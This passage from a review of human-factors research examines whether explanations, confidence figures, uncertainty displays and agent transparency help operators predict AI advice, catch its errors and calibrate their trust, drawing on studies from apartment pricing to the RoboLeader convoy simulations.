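where each sum covers the four clips. Suppose someone gets two clips right and two wrong at first, always with confidence 0.6, so the sum is 0. With the explanation, they get three right and one wrong at confidence 0.8, so the sum is 2.4 − 0.8 = 1.6, which is also their score. The measure rewards people for being sure when they are right and penalises them for being sure when they are wrong.

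On average, people who saw the tree got about 1.2 more of the four predictions right than people who read either text. The tree and the program both led to higher combined scores than the simplified text. Yet participants rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree or the program. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the formats.

Tambwekar and Gombolay also report that people with little experience of computer science improved their predictions more with the simplified text than with the tree. This is hard to reconcile with the overall result, because only 46 of the 231 participants reported any such experience, so the other 185 should have dominated the average. These findings don't justify giving everyone a tree, or giving text to operators without a technical background. An organisation can find out which format works better for its own staff by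 testing their predictions on a few dozen cases.

Surveys can't detect this kind of mismatch. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 users of AI in South Korea, who each answered questions about a system of their own choice. People who thought their system explained itself well also tended to say they understood it, and those who said they understood it tended to trust it more. Perceived accuracy was more strongly associated with trust than felt understanding was. Rehman warns that these answers do not demonstrate comprehension and that users may overestimate how well they understand. The survey is therefore evidence only about how felt understanding relates to acceptance.

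Some explanations do not help people predict a model's outputs. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit a text and see how a model's output changed, and some also read an explanation of each output. When they then predicted the model's outputs on new examples, those who had read explanations did no better than those who had not, and accuracy was only slightly above guessing. This was true even for a linear model, which adds up a weight for each word and which researchers usually consider easy to interpret.

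Explanations written by language models did help people in Hong and Roth's 2026 experiment, but their task was easier because they had already seen GPT-4's answer to a similar question. An explanation of one answer may be enough to help people predict the answer to a similar question without showing them how the model will behave on unrelated ones. An operator needs to make both kinds of prediction, because some days differ from the day before by a single line outage and others are unlike any she has seen.

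### Predicting a model without noticing its errors

Even an operator who can predict an AI well may fail to notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) showed this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a real linear regression model. Some were given a model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others one that used eight. Half of each group saw the model's formula, and the other half saw only its output. All participants saw all eight features of each apartment.

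In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the apartment's price themselves. Those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's output. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's output, although following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

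The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was far too high. People who had seen a formula corrected this price less than people who had not. A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices had the same result.

The formula shows how this can happen. It added $350,000 for each bathroom, so three bathrooms added $1,050,000, which is $700,000 more than one would have added. A participant who did this sum would predict the model's output very well using only the formula. To see that the output was unreasonable, they also had to notice that hardly anyone needs three bathrooms for one bedroom, which the two-feature formula didn't take into account.

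Similarly, an operator who knows the grid tool's rule could correctly predict its advice on a day when maintenance work makes that advice bad. Knowing the rule helps her only if she also considers what it leaves out, such as the maintenance work.

This doesn't explain why people did worse with the formula than without it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that it overloaded them with information, and they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. Two later experiments support this. In the third, people estimated every price themselves before they heard about the model, and those who then saw a formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some people also saw a note that drew attention to unusual apartments, and seeing the formula put them at essentially no disadvantage. The formula therefore seems to have done harm by distracting people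 from the apartment. People who saw the eight-feature formula, and so had the most information, did worst at predicting the model's prices and at pricing ordinary apartments.

The participants were laypeople, and an estate agent would probably have noticed the third bathroom whether or not the formula was shown. But expertise helps an operator catch an error only if she looks at the relevant information, and reading an explanation takes attention away from the rest of the screen. Warning operators that a case is unusual may help them detect errors more than fully explaining the AI's reasoning would.

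### When an explanation lets an operator check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) proposes that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify whether the AI's output is correct, so a faithful account of the AI's reasoning doesn't help by itself. The theory is meant to explain why explanations rarely lead to complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone.

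Suppose the grid tool recommends "switch", with the explanation that a failure of line 7 would load line 4 to 120% of its limit. The operator can run that failure in her own simulator, and if line 4 stays at 90%, she knows the explanation is false. If the explanation is instead that the load forecast contributed 40% to the decision and the solar forecast 35%, she has nothing to compare these figures with. They may describe the calculation accurately, but they would look the same whether the advice was good or bad.

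If an operator checks a tool's explanation in a simulator that uses the same forecast as the tool, the check will repeat any error in that forecast, so she also has to compare the forecast with the live readings. Checking also has to take less time than solving the problem without the tool, or she might as well ignore the advice.

Fok argues that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the method of explanation. This seems right for many predictions in medicine. If an AI predicts that a patient will deteriorate overnight, a nurse can check the blood pressure it cites but has to wait to find out whether the prediction was correct. Grid operators can check a proposed plan within minutes by running a load-flow calculation to see whether it keeps the lines within their limits under a given forecast. The theory therefore implies that explanations are more likely to help with tools that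 propose plans than with tools that predict events.

Fok's claim that explanations are useful *only* for verification is probably too strong. An operator who learns from explanations that the tool ignores voltage can use that knowledge later, when she has no time to check anything and relies on a mental model of the tool's error boundary. The theory fits explanations of single outputs better than it fits this kind of learning.

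It also matters whether an operator's reliance is graded by its outcome or by her strategy, a distinction Fok makes. Suppose a tool is right in 98% of cases like the one she faces, and she accepts its advice without time to check it. If the advice turns out to be wrong, she shouldn't have relied on it when judged by the outcome, but her strategy was sensible. An explanation can't prevent this kind of mistake unless it gives her something to check.

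### Task context or an explanation

A designer can show the operator the conditions an AI is working in instead of explaining its reasoning. Srivastava and Feigh compared the two approaches in the simulated Mars landing described earlier, using the version of the computer that was right 60% of the time. They analysed data from 180 people recruited online. Some saw only the trajectory charts, some first saw the landing conditions (the context), some got an explanation with the computer's verdict, and some got both.

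The explanation was one sentence that cited two or three of the charts as reasons for the verdict. People with no help beyond the charts made the right final decision about 70% of the time, compared with about 80% for people who also had context, an explanation or both. The three groups with extra help did not differ significantly from one another, and in each of them acceptance of wrong verdicts fell towards 40%.

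The sentence probably worked because people could check it against the charts on their screens. For cases where the computer was wrong, the researchers wrote a sentence citing charts that were ambiguous or contradicted the verdict, so anyone who looked at the charts could see that the reason was weak. A real AI's mistakes may come with reasons that look sound. The sentence would then help much less, or might even persuade people to accept the error.

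Srivastava and Feigh conclude that context reduces overreliance more than explanations do. Their evidence is that people who got only the explanation changed their first decision to match the computer slightly more often. But this measure also counts good changes, made when the computer was right. People who had seen the context may also have made better first decisions and had less reason to change them. The paper reports a p-value below 0.0001 for the overall difference between the four groups, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.02 and doesn't show which groups differed.

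The researchers also say that people with context could better tell in which conditions the computer failed. They did not ask participants about this, but inferred it from their decisions. The data for the group with no help and the group with context came from earlier experiments, which makes the comparison weaker than if the researchers had assigned everyone at random at the same time. The experiment does show that a simple display of the conditions can do about as well as an explanation. A designer can add such a display without knowing how the AI works internally.

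### Descriptive and prescriptive explanations

A descriptive explanation gives operators information for their own decisions, while a prescriptive one guides them towards a particular choice. *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, 2022) compared the two in a game in which players defend cities by shooting down missiles. Thirty per cent of the missiles were harmless. A simulated agent could aim on the player's behalf, and 20% of its decisions were wrong. The 180 participants, recruited online and aged 18 to 34, each saw one of six displays.

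The table shows how each display changed performance when people aimed for themselves, compared with a session without help. Precision is the share of the missiles they hit that were real threats, and recall is the share of real threats they hit.

| Display | Type | Change in precision | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers for the order of targets | Descriptive | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| Predicted paths of the missiles | Descriptive | +0.05 | +0.03 |
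| Graph of the team's performance | Descriptive | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Red triangles on threats, green shapes on the rest | Prescriptive | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Red squares, larger for urgent threats | Prescriptive | +0.01 | +0.07 |
| The agent's planned path between targets | Prescriptive | −0.01 | −0.09 |

Daronnat and colleagues conclude that descriptive displays work better because they help people make their own decisions and understand the task. The precision results support the claim that these displays work better. However, the best display for recall was prescriptive, the one with red squares, and much of the disadvantage of prescriptive displays comes from the planned path alone. The classification is also debatable, because numbers showing which missile to shoot first look like a recommendation. If they counted as prescriptive, the case for descriptive displays would rest largely on the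 missile paths.

This experiment provides no evidence that people understood more. The researchers measured situation awareness only with the short form of SART, a self-rating, and found no significant differences between the displays. They inferred better understanding from better precision, but a player can hit the right missiles by following the numbers.

The missile paths are still interesting because a player can check them against the situation, seeing at once whether a path leads to a city without relying on the agent's opinion. To use a red square, she has to trust the agent's judgement of what is urgent. For a grid operator, the equivalent of a missile path would be a chart of the hourly load on line 4 after the proposed switching, which she could read whether or not she followed the advice.

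### Chatbots and dashboards

Unlike the fixed displays above, a language model can explain data in conversation and answer follow-up questions. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot built on GPT-4o with a conventional, non-AI dashboard of charts and filters. Both gave access to the same synthetic data about a factory. Each of the 134 participants, who were managers in manufacturing and related industries, used one of the two interfaces for three tasks of increasing complexity. The easiest task was to find the day with the lowest consumption.

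| Task | Accuracy with chatbot | Accuracy with dashboard | Time with chatbot | Time with dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 93% | 86% | 81 s | 118 s |
| Middle | 87% | 83% | 209 s | 181 s |
| Hardest | 47% | 50% | 380 s | 339 s |

Across all the tasks, managers' accuracy and speed did not differ significantly between the two interfaces. The chatbot saved time on the easiest task, and its accuracy advantage shrank significantly from the easiest task to the hardest. Managers who used it reported less mental workload, though this advantage also shrank as the tasks became harder.

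Figliè and colleagues think the dashboard caught up because it keeps many figures in view at once. A chatbot's answers arrive one after another, so the user has to remember earlier ones or scroll back to compare them. This is plausible, but everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice may also have made the managers faster with the dashboard. GPT-4o was no longer a leading model by 2026, and a stronger model might have done better on the hardest task.

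The experiment tested the managers' answers but not their comprehension, and a manager could copy a correct answer from the chatbot without understanding it. Low workload could mean either that the interface is good or that the user has stopped thinking about the data, and these results can't distinguish the two.

The managers' statements suggest that they wanted to check the chatbot's answers. Managers who used the chatbot were no more willing to act on their tool's information alone than those who used the dashboard. They were significantly more willing to rely on it when the question added that they had verified it with another analytical tool. This result is exploratory and based on intentions stated in an unvalidated questionnaire.

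Figliè and colleagues recommend combining conversation with charts and evidence that users can verify, though they did not test this combination. In a control room, for example, a chatbot could show the hourly load chart and the time of the forecast next to its answer that line 4 will overload at noon. The operator could then see that the forecast was made the previous evening.

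## Experiments on confidence displays

A confidence display gives an operator less to read than an explanation does. Suppose the hypothetical grid tool advises "switch" with 80% confidence. If the figure is accurate, advice shown with that figure is right about 80% of the time. But the operator can't tell from it what the tool's reasons are, whether today's advice is right, or when the tool will become less reliable. The figure may drop to 55% an hour later because clouds have moved in, and she can expect that drop only if she already knows that the tool does badly in changeable weather.

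### Calibration and discrimination

A display is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often the AI is right. To measure the mismatch, researchers sort cases into groups by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, use this standard formula:

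calibration error = Σ (n / N) × |confidence − accuracy|

where n is the number of cases in a group and N the total. Suppose the grid tool shows only two levels of confidence over 100 cases:

| Stated confidence | Cases | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 | 0 |

The calibration error is 0.09, all of it from the cases shown at 90%, which an operator is least likely to check. The error figure doesn't show which cases it comes from. It also doesn't show that the tool overstates its accuracy, since a tool that understated its accuracy by the same amount would get the same score.

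A useful display needs both good calibration and discrimination, meaning that right outputs get higher figures than wrong ones. The tool in the table is right in 69 of the 100 cases. If it displayed 69% every time, its calibration error would be zero, but the operator could not tell which advice to check. The usual measure of discrimination, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right output has a higher figure than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The tool scores about 0.58 if ties count as half.

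Language models can have the same weakness. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example of a model with well-calibrated confidence that is wrong 25% of the time. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding its less confident answers, the model would have to withhold more than half of its correct ones. An operator who checked those less confident answers instead would spend most of her effort on answers that were right.

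### Noisy data and unfamiliar cases

An AI's output can be uncertain because the data are noisy (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the case is unlike the AI's training data (epistemic uncertainty). *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with software that identifies enemy vehicles in images. The uncertainty is aleatoric if an image resembles the training images but doesn't show the features that distinguish two types of vehicle, and epistemic if the vehicle has a camouflage pattern that was absent from the training images. More training data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

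The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. On a day of broken cloud, solar output is hard to forecast, but the grid tool has a record of hundreds of such days, so the operator can trust its figure of 60% and prepare a fallback. During a solar eclipse, which the training data may not include, the tool has no comparable record, so she should distrust the figure even if it is high. She can't tell from a single percentage which of these situations she is in.

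In another of Tomsett and colleagues' examples, the software has wrongly learned to tell vehicle types apart by their camouflage, so it may assign high confidence to a wrong answer, with neither kind of warning. An analyst who knows that the enemy paints every type of vehicle in several patterns could spot this mistake from an explanation. If a vehicle has a new pattern, however, the explanation could be meaningless, and a display of epistemic uncertainty would be more useful. Tomsett and colleagues therefore propose that AI systems offer both, but they did not test this on people.

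### Pilots and an icing aid

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a confidence display on 30 instructor pilots. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, using a neural-network decision aid that helped them detect and handle icing on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, which was 70%. The others saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence. According to Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, the display showed the current confidence level and the levels from the four previous trials.

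Pilots with the changing display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it didn't work. Price reports that the pilots who knew only the overall reliability made twice as many errors on the main task.

McGuirl and Sarter also asked the pilots to estimate how often the aid was right, and those with the changing display gave more accurate estimates. Unlike a self-rating, this tests what pilots believed about the AI, but only narrowly, because a pilot can know how often an aid is right without knowing in what weather it fails.

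During each session, the pilots also had to watch a panel for an equipment failure. Every pilot missed it, with or without the changing display. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the display didn't demand extra attention. Price objects that because every pilot missed the failure, the test can't show whether the display made the pilots worse at monitoring the panel.

In Price's own experiment, participants chose prescription drug plans using a decision aid that displayed its confidence in various ways or not at all. The displays made no difference to trust or performance. Price suspects that their value depends on the type of task, which seems plausible. A pilot who doubts the aid's advice can watch how the aircraft responds and change course, while someone who doubts advice about a drug plan has to do the comparison that the aid was supposed to do for her.

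### Confidence compared with explanations

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) compared a confidence figure with an explanation. The researchers hired 72 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether a person in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. A real machine-learning model made the same judgement. Participants first gave their own answer, then chose between it and the model's. Half had to choose without seeing the model's answer. Some also learned how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

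People who saw the confidence figure relied on the model significantly more when its confidence was above 80%, and seemed to rely on it slightly less when its confidence was below 60%. People who didn't see the figure relied on the model about equally at every level. The figure had the same effect whether or not people could see the model's answer.

This better-targeted reliance did not make the final decisions more accurate. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. Cases that were hard for the model were also hard for the participants, so when its confidence was low, their own answers were no better. If the grid tool is right 60% of the time at its lowest confidence, and the operator would be right 55% of the time without it, she should still follow its advice unless she has relevant information that the tool lacks.

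Zhang and colleagues tested the explanation on nine more people, who saw a chart of how much each fact had contributed to the model's answer. They relied on the model about equally at every level of confidence, as did the nine comparable people who had seen neither a confidence figure nor an explanation. The researchers also found no significant effect on accuracy. With nine people per group, they could have detected only a large effect, and the explanation group took part in a separate experiment. The comparison suggests that confidence figures are better than explanations at showing people when to rely on an AI, but it is weak evidence that explanations can't do this.

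### Confidence in a language model's words

A language model usually expresses its confidence in words, if at all. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people could judge an answer's correctness from those words. The 301 participants, US residents recruited online, each read 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers also calculated each model's internal confidence, which participants never saw, from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

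In the first experiment, participants read the models' ordinary explanations. The models' internal confidence distinguished right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. The participants' estimates had an AUC of only about 0.6, slightly better than guessing. They also generally overestimated the accuracy of the two models that answered multiple-choice questions.

In the second experiment, the researchers had the models say that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Participants were more confident in an answer when the model expressed more certainty, so they could interpret these phrases. Longer explanations also made participants more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Operators may likewise take a long justification as a sign that the advice is reliable.

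Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence. People's estimates for these responses were closer to the models' actual accuracy and better at distinguishing right from wrong answers. This is promising, but no participant used an assistant whose phrases always matched its internal confidence. People might read the phrases differently after a few dozen answers from such an assistant.

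Later work has found similar benefits from hedging, though not for every method. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) tested 210 people who read messages between two partners solving a puzzle, in which a "Helper" gave instructions and a "Worker" placed the pieces. Hedged messages lowered the Worker's apparent confidence from 85.5 to 58.5 on a 100-point scale, and people got better at telling right moves from wrong ones, though they also accepted somewhat fewer of the right moves (74% compared with 79%). In an exploratory version, the messages contained hedges only when a measure of uncertainty passed a threshold. Apparent confidence fell about as far, but people's ability to tell right moves from wrong ones did not improve in the same way, which suggests that hedging helps only when the hedges appear in the right places.

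A model's stated confidence may not reliably indicate where it is likely to be wrong. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which language models stated an average confidence of 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations. Newer models may do better, but a developer would have to check this before showing their stated confidence to operators.

### An uncertainty band for nurse schedules

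*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, October 2026) examined how hospital professionals read a graphic of uncertainty. The 16 participants, 12 ward managers or their assistants and four registered nurses, used a prototype that forecast patients' care needs and staff absences for the next 30 days. A neural network produced the forecasts, but the band around them, which was supposed to contain the true value 95% of the time, was drawn by hand to suit the questions.

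Each participant used three versions of the forecast. One showed only a line, another added an uncertainty band, and the third also compared earlier forecasts with what had happened. A note explained that a wider band meant more uncertainty. The researchers asked participants to name the days that met a certain condition, and scored their answers from 0 to 1 for how well they matched the correct days. Participants also rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 7.

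| | Line only | Line and band | Line, band and past forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days that need action | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Days with least uncertainty about care needs | – | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Days with most uncertainty about absences | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Confidence in decisions (1 to 7) | 5.00 | 3.94 | 4.44 |

Participants could find the days that needed action but often misread the band. Many looked for its highest or lowest point instead of its width, which shows the uncertainty. For example, if the band runs from 8 to 9 nurses on Monday and from 4 to 8 on Tuesday, Monday has the higher peak but Tuesday is much more uncertain. On the question about absences, participants found significantly more of the correct days when the display included past forecasts. The past forecasts may have helped, but everyone used this version last, so practice could also explain the improvement.

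Confidence was significantly lower with the band than with the line alone. This doesn't show whether participants understood more or less. Suppose an operator is 90% sure of a decision and a new display reduces this to 70%. If she is right 70% of the time, her confidence now matches her accuracy, but if she is right 95% of the time, the display has made her more underconfident. Confidence can fall because a graphic is confusing or because it correctly shows that the future is hard to predict.

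The interviews suggest that confusion was at least part of the reason. One participant asked what the difference was between the forecast and its uncertainty. Another understood the uncertainty and said that if it was high for absences, that would be a reason to plan extra staff. The test scores are not enough to determine whether confusion was a cause, because they measure how well people read the chart, and the confidence ratings may also reflect doubts about whether the forecast would come true. Across the study, people with better scores were not significantly more or less confident.

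In a later part of the study, Rollwagen and colleagues used eye-tracking to compare advice on shift changes with and without explanations. Participants who saw explanations spent a larger share of their time looking at the advice and a smaller share on the schedule. They accepted about as many suggestions as the other participants and were about as confident. The eye-tracking results therefore don't show how people read the uncertainty band.

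### Numbers, words, ranges and graphics

Each format gives an operator different information:

| Format | Example | What she can read from it | What she can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | "Right 8 times out of 10 in similar cases" | How likely the advice is to be right | What makes a case similar |
| Words | "Somewhat sure" | Whether the tool is more or less sure than usual | How likely the advice is to be right |
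| Range | "Line 4 will carry 70 to 110% of its limit" | Whether an overload is possible | How likely the overload is |
| Gauge, colour or face | A bar that is three-quarters full | Large changes, at a glance | Small differences |

A range is most useful when the operator has a limit to compare it with. From the range in the table, she can see that she needs a plan for an overload, even if the central forecast is well below the limit. She can't learn this from "80% confident" unless she knows exactly what the 80% refers to.

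Numbers can be easier to use when they are given as frequencies. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a skin cancer screening experiment by Cao and colleagues, in which expressing uncertainty as a frequency helped people rely on the AI more appropriately. A frequency also makes it clearer that the figure describes a group of cases, not just the one the operator is looking at.

Graphics depend on conventions that people may not share. Price describes a target-detection experiment by Spain and Bliss (2009) in which a red bar meant 75% confidence and a yellow one 25%. An operator used to red alarms could easily take red to mean the lower confidence, although the bars also displayed the number. Participants followed the advice more at 75%, so they evidently understood the display, but the result doesn't show whether they used the colour, the length of the bar or the number.

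Driving studies show that it is difficult to compare graphics by their effect on trust, because a rise or fall in trust doesn't show what people learned from a display. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) reviews one study in which a simple human-like symbol of uncertainty increased both situation awareness and trust. In another, abstract bars made drivers trust the automation less but take control sooner, which left them better off if the automation was about to fail.

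Designers also have to decide which part of an answer a confidence mark applies to. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marks on three parts of a language model's answer: single words or word fragments, relations between parts of the answer, and the whole answer. Marks on single words made people agree with the AI more, without making them better at detecting errors. Marks on relations led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the marks instead. For an operator, this would defeat the purpose of a warning, which is to prompt her to check sources other than the AI.

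### Miscalibrated and neglected figures

A badly calibrated display can make an operator's decisions worse. In the earlier table, the grid tool is right in 45 of the 60 cases where it displays 90% confidence. Suppose the operator would get 48 of these right on her own. If she believes the figure, she will follow the tool and make three more mistakes than she would alone. With an accurate figure of 75%, she would know to rely on her own judgement.

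*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that people benefited less from an AI's help when it overstated or understated its confidence. An overconfident AI improved people's accuracy by about 4.7 points less than a well-calibrated one did, which the analysis attributed to people relying on the AI when they shouldn't have. When the AI was underconfident, people lost accuracy by rejecting help they should have accepted.

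Calibration can also get worse after a system enters service. Engineers may find that predictions made with 80% confidence were right 80% of the time on last year's data, but new solar parks could change the grid enough that this no longer holds. An operator can't see this from the display, so engineers who monitor the tool should also check its stated confidence. They should check calm days and storms separately, because errors in opposite directions could otherwise cancel out.

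Operators may also ignore an accurate figure. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time, but they were right in only 49.8% of cases after seeing its answers. If the AI did as well in the experiment as it had before, participants would have done much better by always accepting its answer. The more confident they were in their own first answer, the less likely they were to switch to the AI's when the two conflicted. The 76% figure described the AI's overall accuracy, and a figure for each case might have had more influence.

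Operators sometimes have good reason to ignore a confidence figure. If a language model's stated confidence is about 94% for every answer, the operator learns nothing from it. One participant in the nurse-scheduling study asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" A planner who can call in a reserve nurse can act on it, but one with no spare staff may not be able to. Designers could make the figure more useful by linking it to an action, such as recommending a simulator check whenever the tool's confidence falls below 70%.

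### The shortage of projection tests

Few experiments on confidence displays seem to have tested projection. McGuirl and Sarter, Zhang and colleagues, and Steyvers and colleagues measured how people relied on an AI or how accurate they thought it was. They didn't ask participants to predict what the AI would do under different conditions, or when its confidence would fall. Rollwagen and colleagues asked about future days, but participants could read the answers off the forecast. By the standard for freeze probes, these questions mostly tested perception, or comprehension where participants had to interpret the band.

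Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing whether people can predict how well a model will do. They asked participants to choose whether to use the model's answer before seeing it, which requires some expectation of its performance. But participants who saw the model's confidence figure didn't have to form this expectation themselves. Those who didn't see the figure relied on the model about equally in easy and hard cases, even after 20 practice rounds with feedback, which suggests they had learned little about where it failed.

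The researchers point out that they measured behaviour, not mental models. An operator with a good mental model might need the confidence figure less often, because she would already know which cases were risky. To build such a model from confidence figures alone, she would have to work out what the low-confidence cases had in common. A reliable figure may also discourage this learning, since she can do well without it.

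A researcher could test this by training two groups of operators on the grid tool, one with confidence figures and one without. She would then test both groups without the figures, asking, for example, whether the tool would become more or less reliable if a weather station stopped sending data. If the operators trained with the figures did better, they had learned something about the tool from the display. If they did worse, they had probably learned to read the figure without learning what made it change.

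## Studies in simulated operational work

Many of the experiments described so far were short online tasks in which people judged one case at a time with nothing else to do. Operators at work have to divide their attention among the AI's advice, other screens and incoming messages while working to a deadline, so they may never read an explanation that would help someone with more time. Simulators let researchers recreate these conditions, and some studies also recruit trained staff. Much of this research concerns agent transparency, the display of an AI agent's goals, reasoning, expected outcomes and uncertainty.

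### The agent transparency model

Jessie Chen of the US Army Research Laboratory and her colleagues proposed a model in 2014 that sorts the information a display can give about an agent into three levels. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, summarise the levels as what the agent is trying to do, why it does it, and what should happen. Suppose an agent proposes a new route for a convoy:

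| Level | What the display adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goals and actions | "Goal: reach checkpoint 4 by 14:30. Proposed action: leave Route A and take Route B." |
| 2 | Reasoning | "There may be a roadside bomb on Route A. Route B is 3 km longer but has no reported threats." |
| 3 | Expected outcomes and uncertainty | "Expected arrival: 14:25. Chance of arriving on time: 80%. Nobody has checked Route B for five hours." |

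The levels are cumulative, so a level 3 display would normally contain all three messages.

Chen and colleagues adapted Endsley's levels of what a person knows to describe what a screen shows. An operator who reads "80%" and can repeat it has only perceived a number, even though it came from a level 3 display. Another operator, who sees only the proposed route, may remember that a bridge on Route B closes at dusk and work out that the convoy will be late. Chen and colleagues assume that each kind of information supports the matching kind of awareness, but researchers have to question the operator to find out whether it did.

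*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* extends the model to agents that work more like teammates than tools, and argues that transparency must then be two-way. For example, the agent might need information about whether the operator is busy on the radio. The paper describes three research programmes that applied the model to a robotic squad member, an agent that mediates between a person and several robots, and an agent that recommends plans.

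### RoboLeader and the convoy

RoboLeader is a simulated agent that directs a team of robots for a human supervisor. Wright and colleagues ran two experiments with it between 2014 and 2016. Each had 60 participants, who were students at the University of Central Florida or local residents and were about 21 years old on average. They trained for an hour and a half and had to score 90% on a test before starting.

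Each participant then took a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city in three missions of about half an hour each. Icons on a map marked possible dangers, and messages from a commander confirmed or cleared them. RoboLeader suggested a change of route six times per mission, and two of the six suggestions were wrong. The participants could always work out the right answer from the map and the messages. They also had to spot threats on the vehicles' camera feeds, ignore messages meant for other units and answer 18 questions per mission. Five people across the two experiments were excluded because they fell asleep.

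One group saw only RoboLeader's recommendation. Another also saw the reason, such as a potential roadside bomb. The third group saw the recommendation, the reason, and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the report. In the low-information experiment, the map showed dangers on the current route only, and participants knew that the alternative was at least as safe. In the high-information experiment, the map showed dangers on both routes, and the reasons listed each danger and how RoboLeader had weighed it.

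The following percentages come from the average scores that Wright and colleagues report:

| Experiment | What RoboLeader displayed | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low information | Recommendation only | 46% | 93% |
| Low information | Recommendation and reason | 81% | 91% |
| Low information | Recommendation, reason and age of report | 56% | 94% |
| High information | Recommendation only | 83% | 69% |
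| High information | Recommendation and reasons | 85% | 68% |
| High information | Recommendation, reasons and age of report | 75% | 74% |

In the low-information experiment, people who saw the reason accepted significantly less wrong advice than people who saw only the recommendation. Six of the 20 people who saw no reason accepted every wrong suggestion. This is some of the clearer evidence that a short explanation can help people catch an agent's errors while they are busy with other work. The reason probably helped because people could check it. For example, if RoboLeader cited a bomb that the commander had just reported as cleared, people could easily tell that its advice was out of date.

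When the display also gave the age of the report, people accepted significantly more wrong advice again. Wright and colleagues think the extra information was ambiguous, so people deferred to RoboLeader. This is plausible, since nobody had told the participants how quickly a report of a bomb goes out of date. Another possibility is that showing the age made RoboLeader look more thorough. The group that saw the age trusted RoboLeader significantly more than the group that saw only the reason.

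The result is weaker evidence against transparency in general than it may seem. The age of a report describes one of the agent's inputs and adds nothing about how the agent reasons. It isn't level 3 information either, because it includes no expected outcome or stated uncertainty. The experiment therefore shows that adding one fact people don't know how to use can cancel the benefit of a good explanation, but not what effect a full level 3 display would have.

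People who saw only the reason gave RoboLeader the lowest ratings for trust and usability, although they made the best decisions. Wright and colleagues suggest that this group was more critical of the agent. As in the Minecraft study, people's preferences were a poor guide to which display helped them.

### What the convoy questions tested

Wright and colleagues tested situation awareness with real-time probes at each of Endsley's levels. For perception, they asked participants about their surroundings, such as how many dump trucks the convoy had passed. For comprehension, they asked why participants were on their current route, and for projection, how safe that route would be.

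In the low-information experiment, seeing the reason improved decisions but had no significant effect on comprehension. Projection scores tended to rise as the display gave more information. The group that saw both the reason and the age of the report had the highest projection scores, but it accepted far more wrong advice than the group that saw only the reason. It also did best on the perception questions, possibly because its members spent less effort checking routes and more looking around. In the high-information experiment, none of the awareness scores differed significantly between the groups.

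These questions were unlikely to detect a better understanding of RoboLeader. Everyone saw the icons on the map, so a participant could explain why she was on a route without knowing anything about the agent's reasoning. Participants were not asked what RoboLeader would recommend if a danger moved or the commander cleared it. The experiments therefore tested awareness of the convoy's situation, and we can only guess from people's decisions what they believed about the agent.

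### More information about the surroundings

Reasons made no detectable difference in the high-information experiment, where all three groups averaged between 13.2 and 13.4 correct decisions out of 18. Accepting every recommendation would have given 12 correct decisions.

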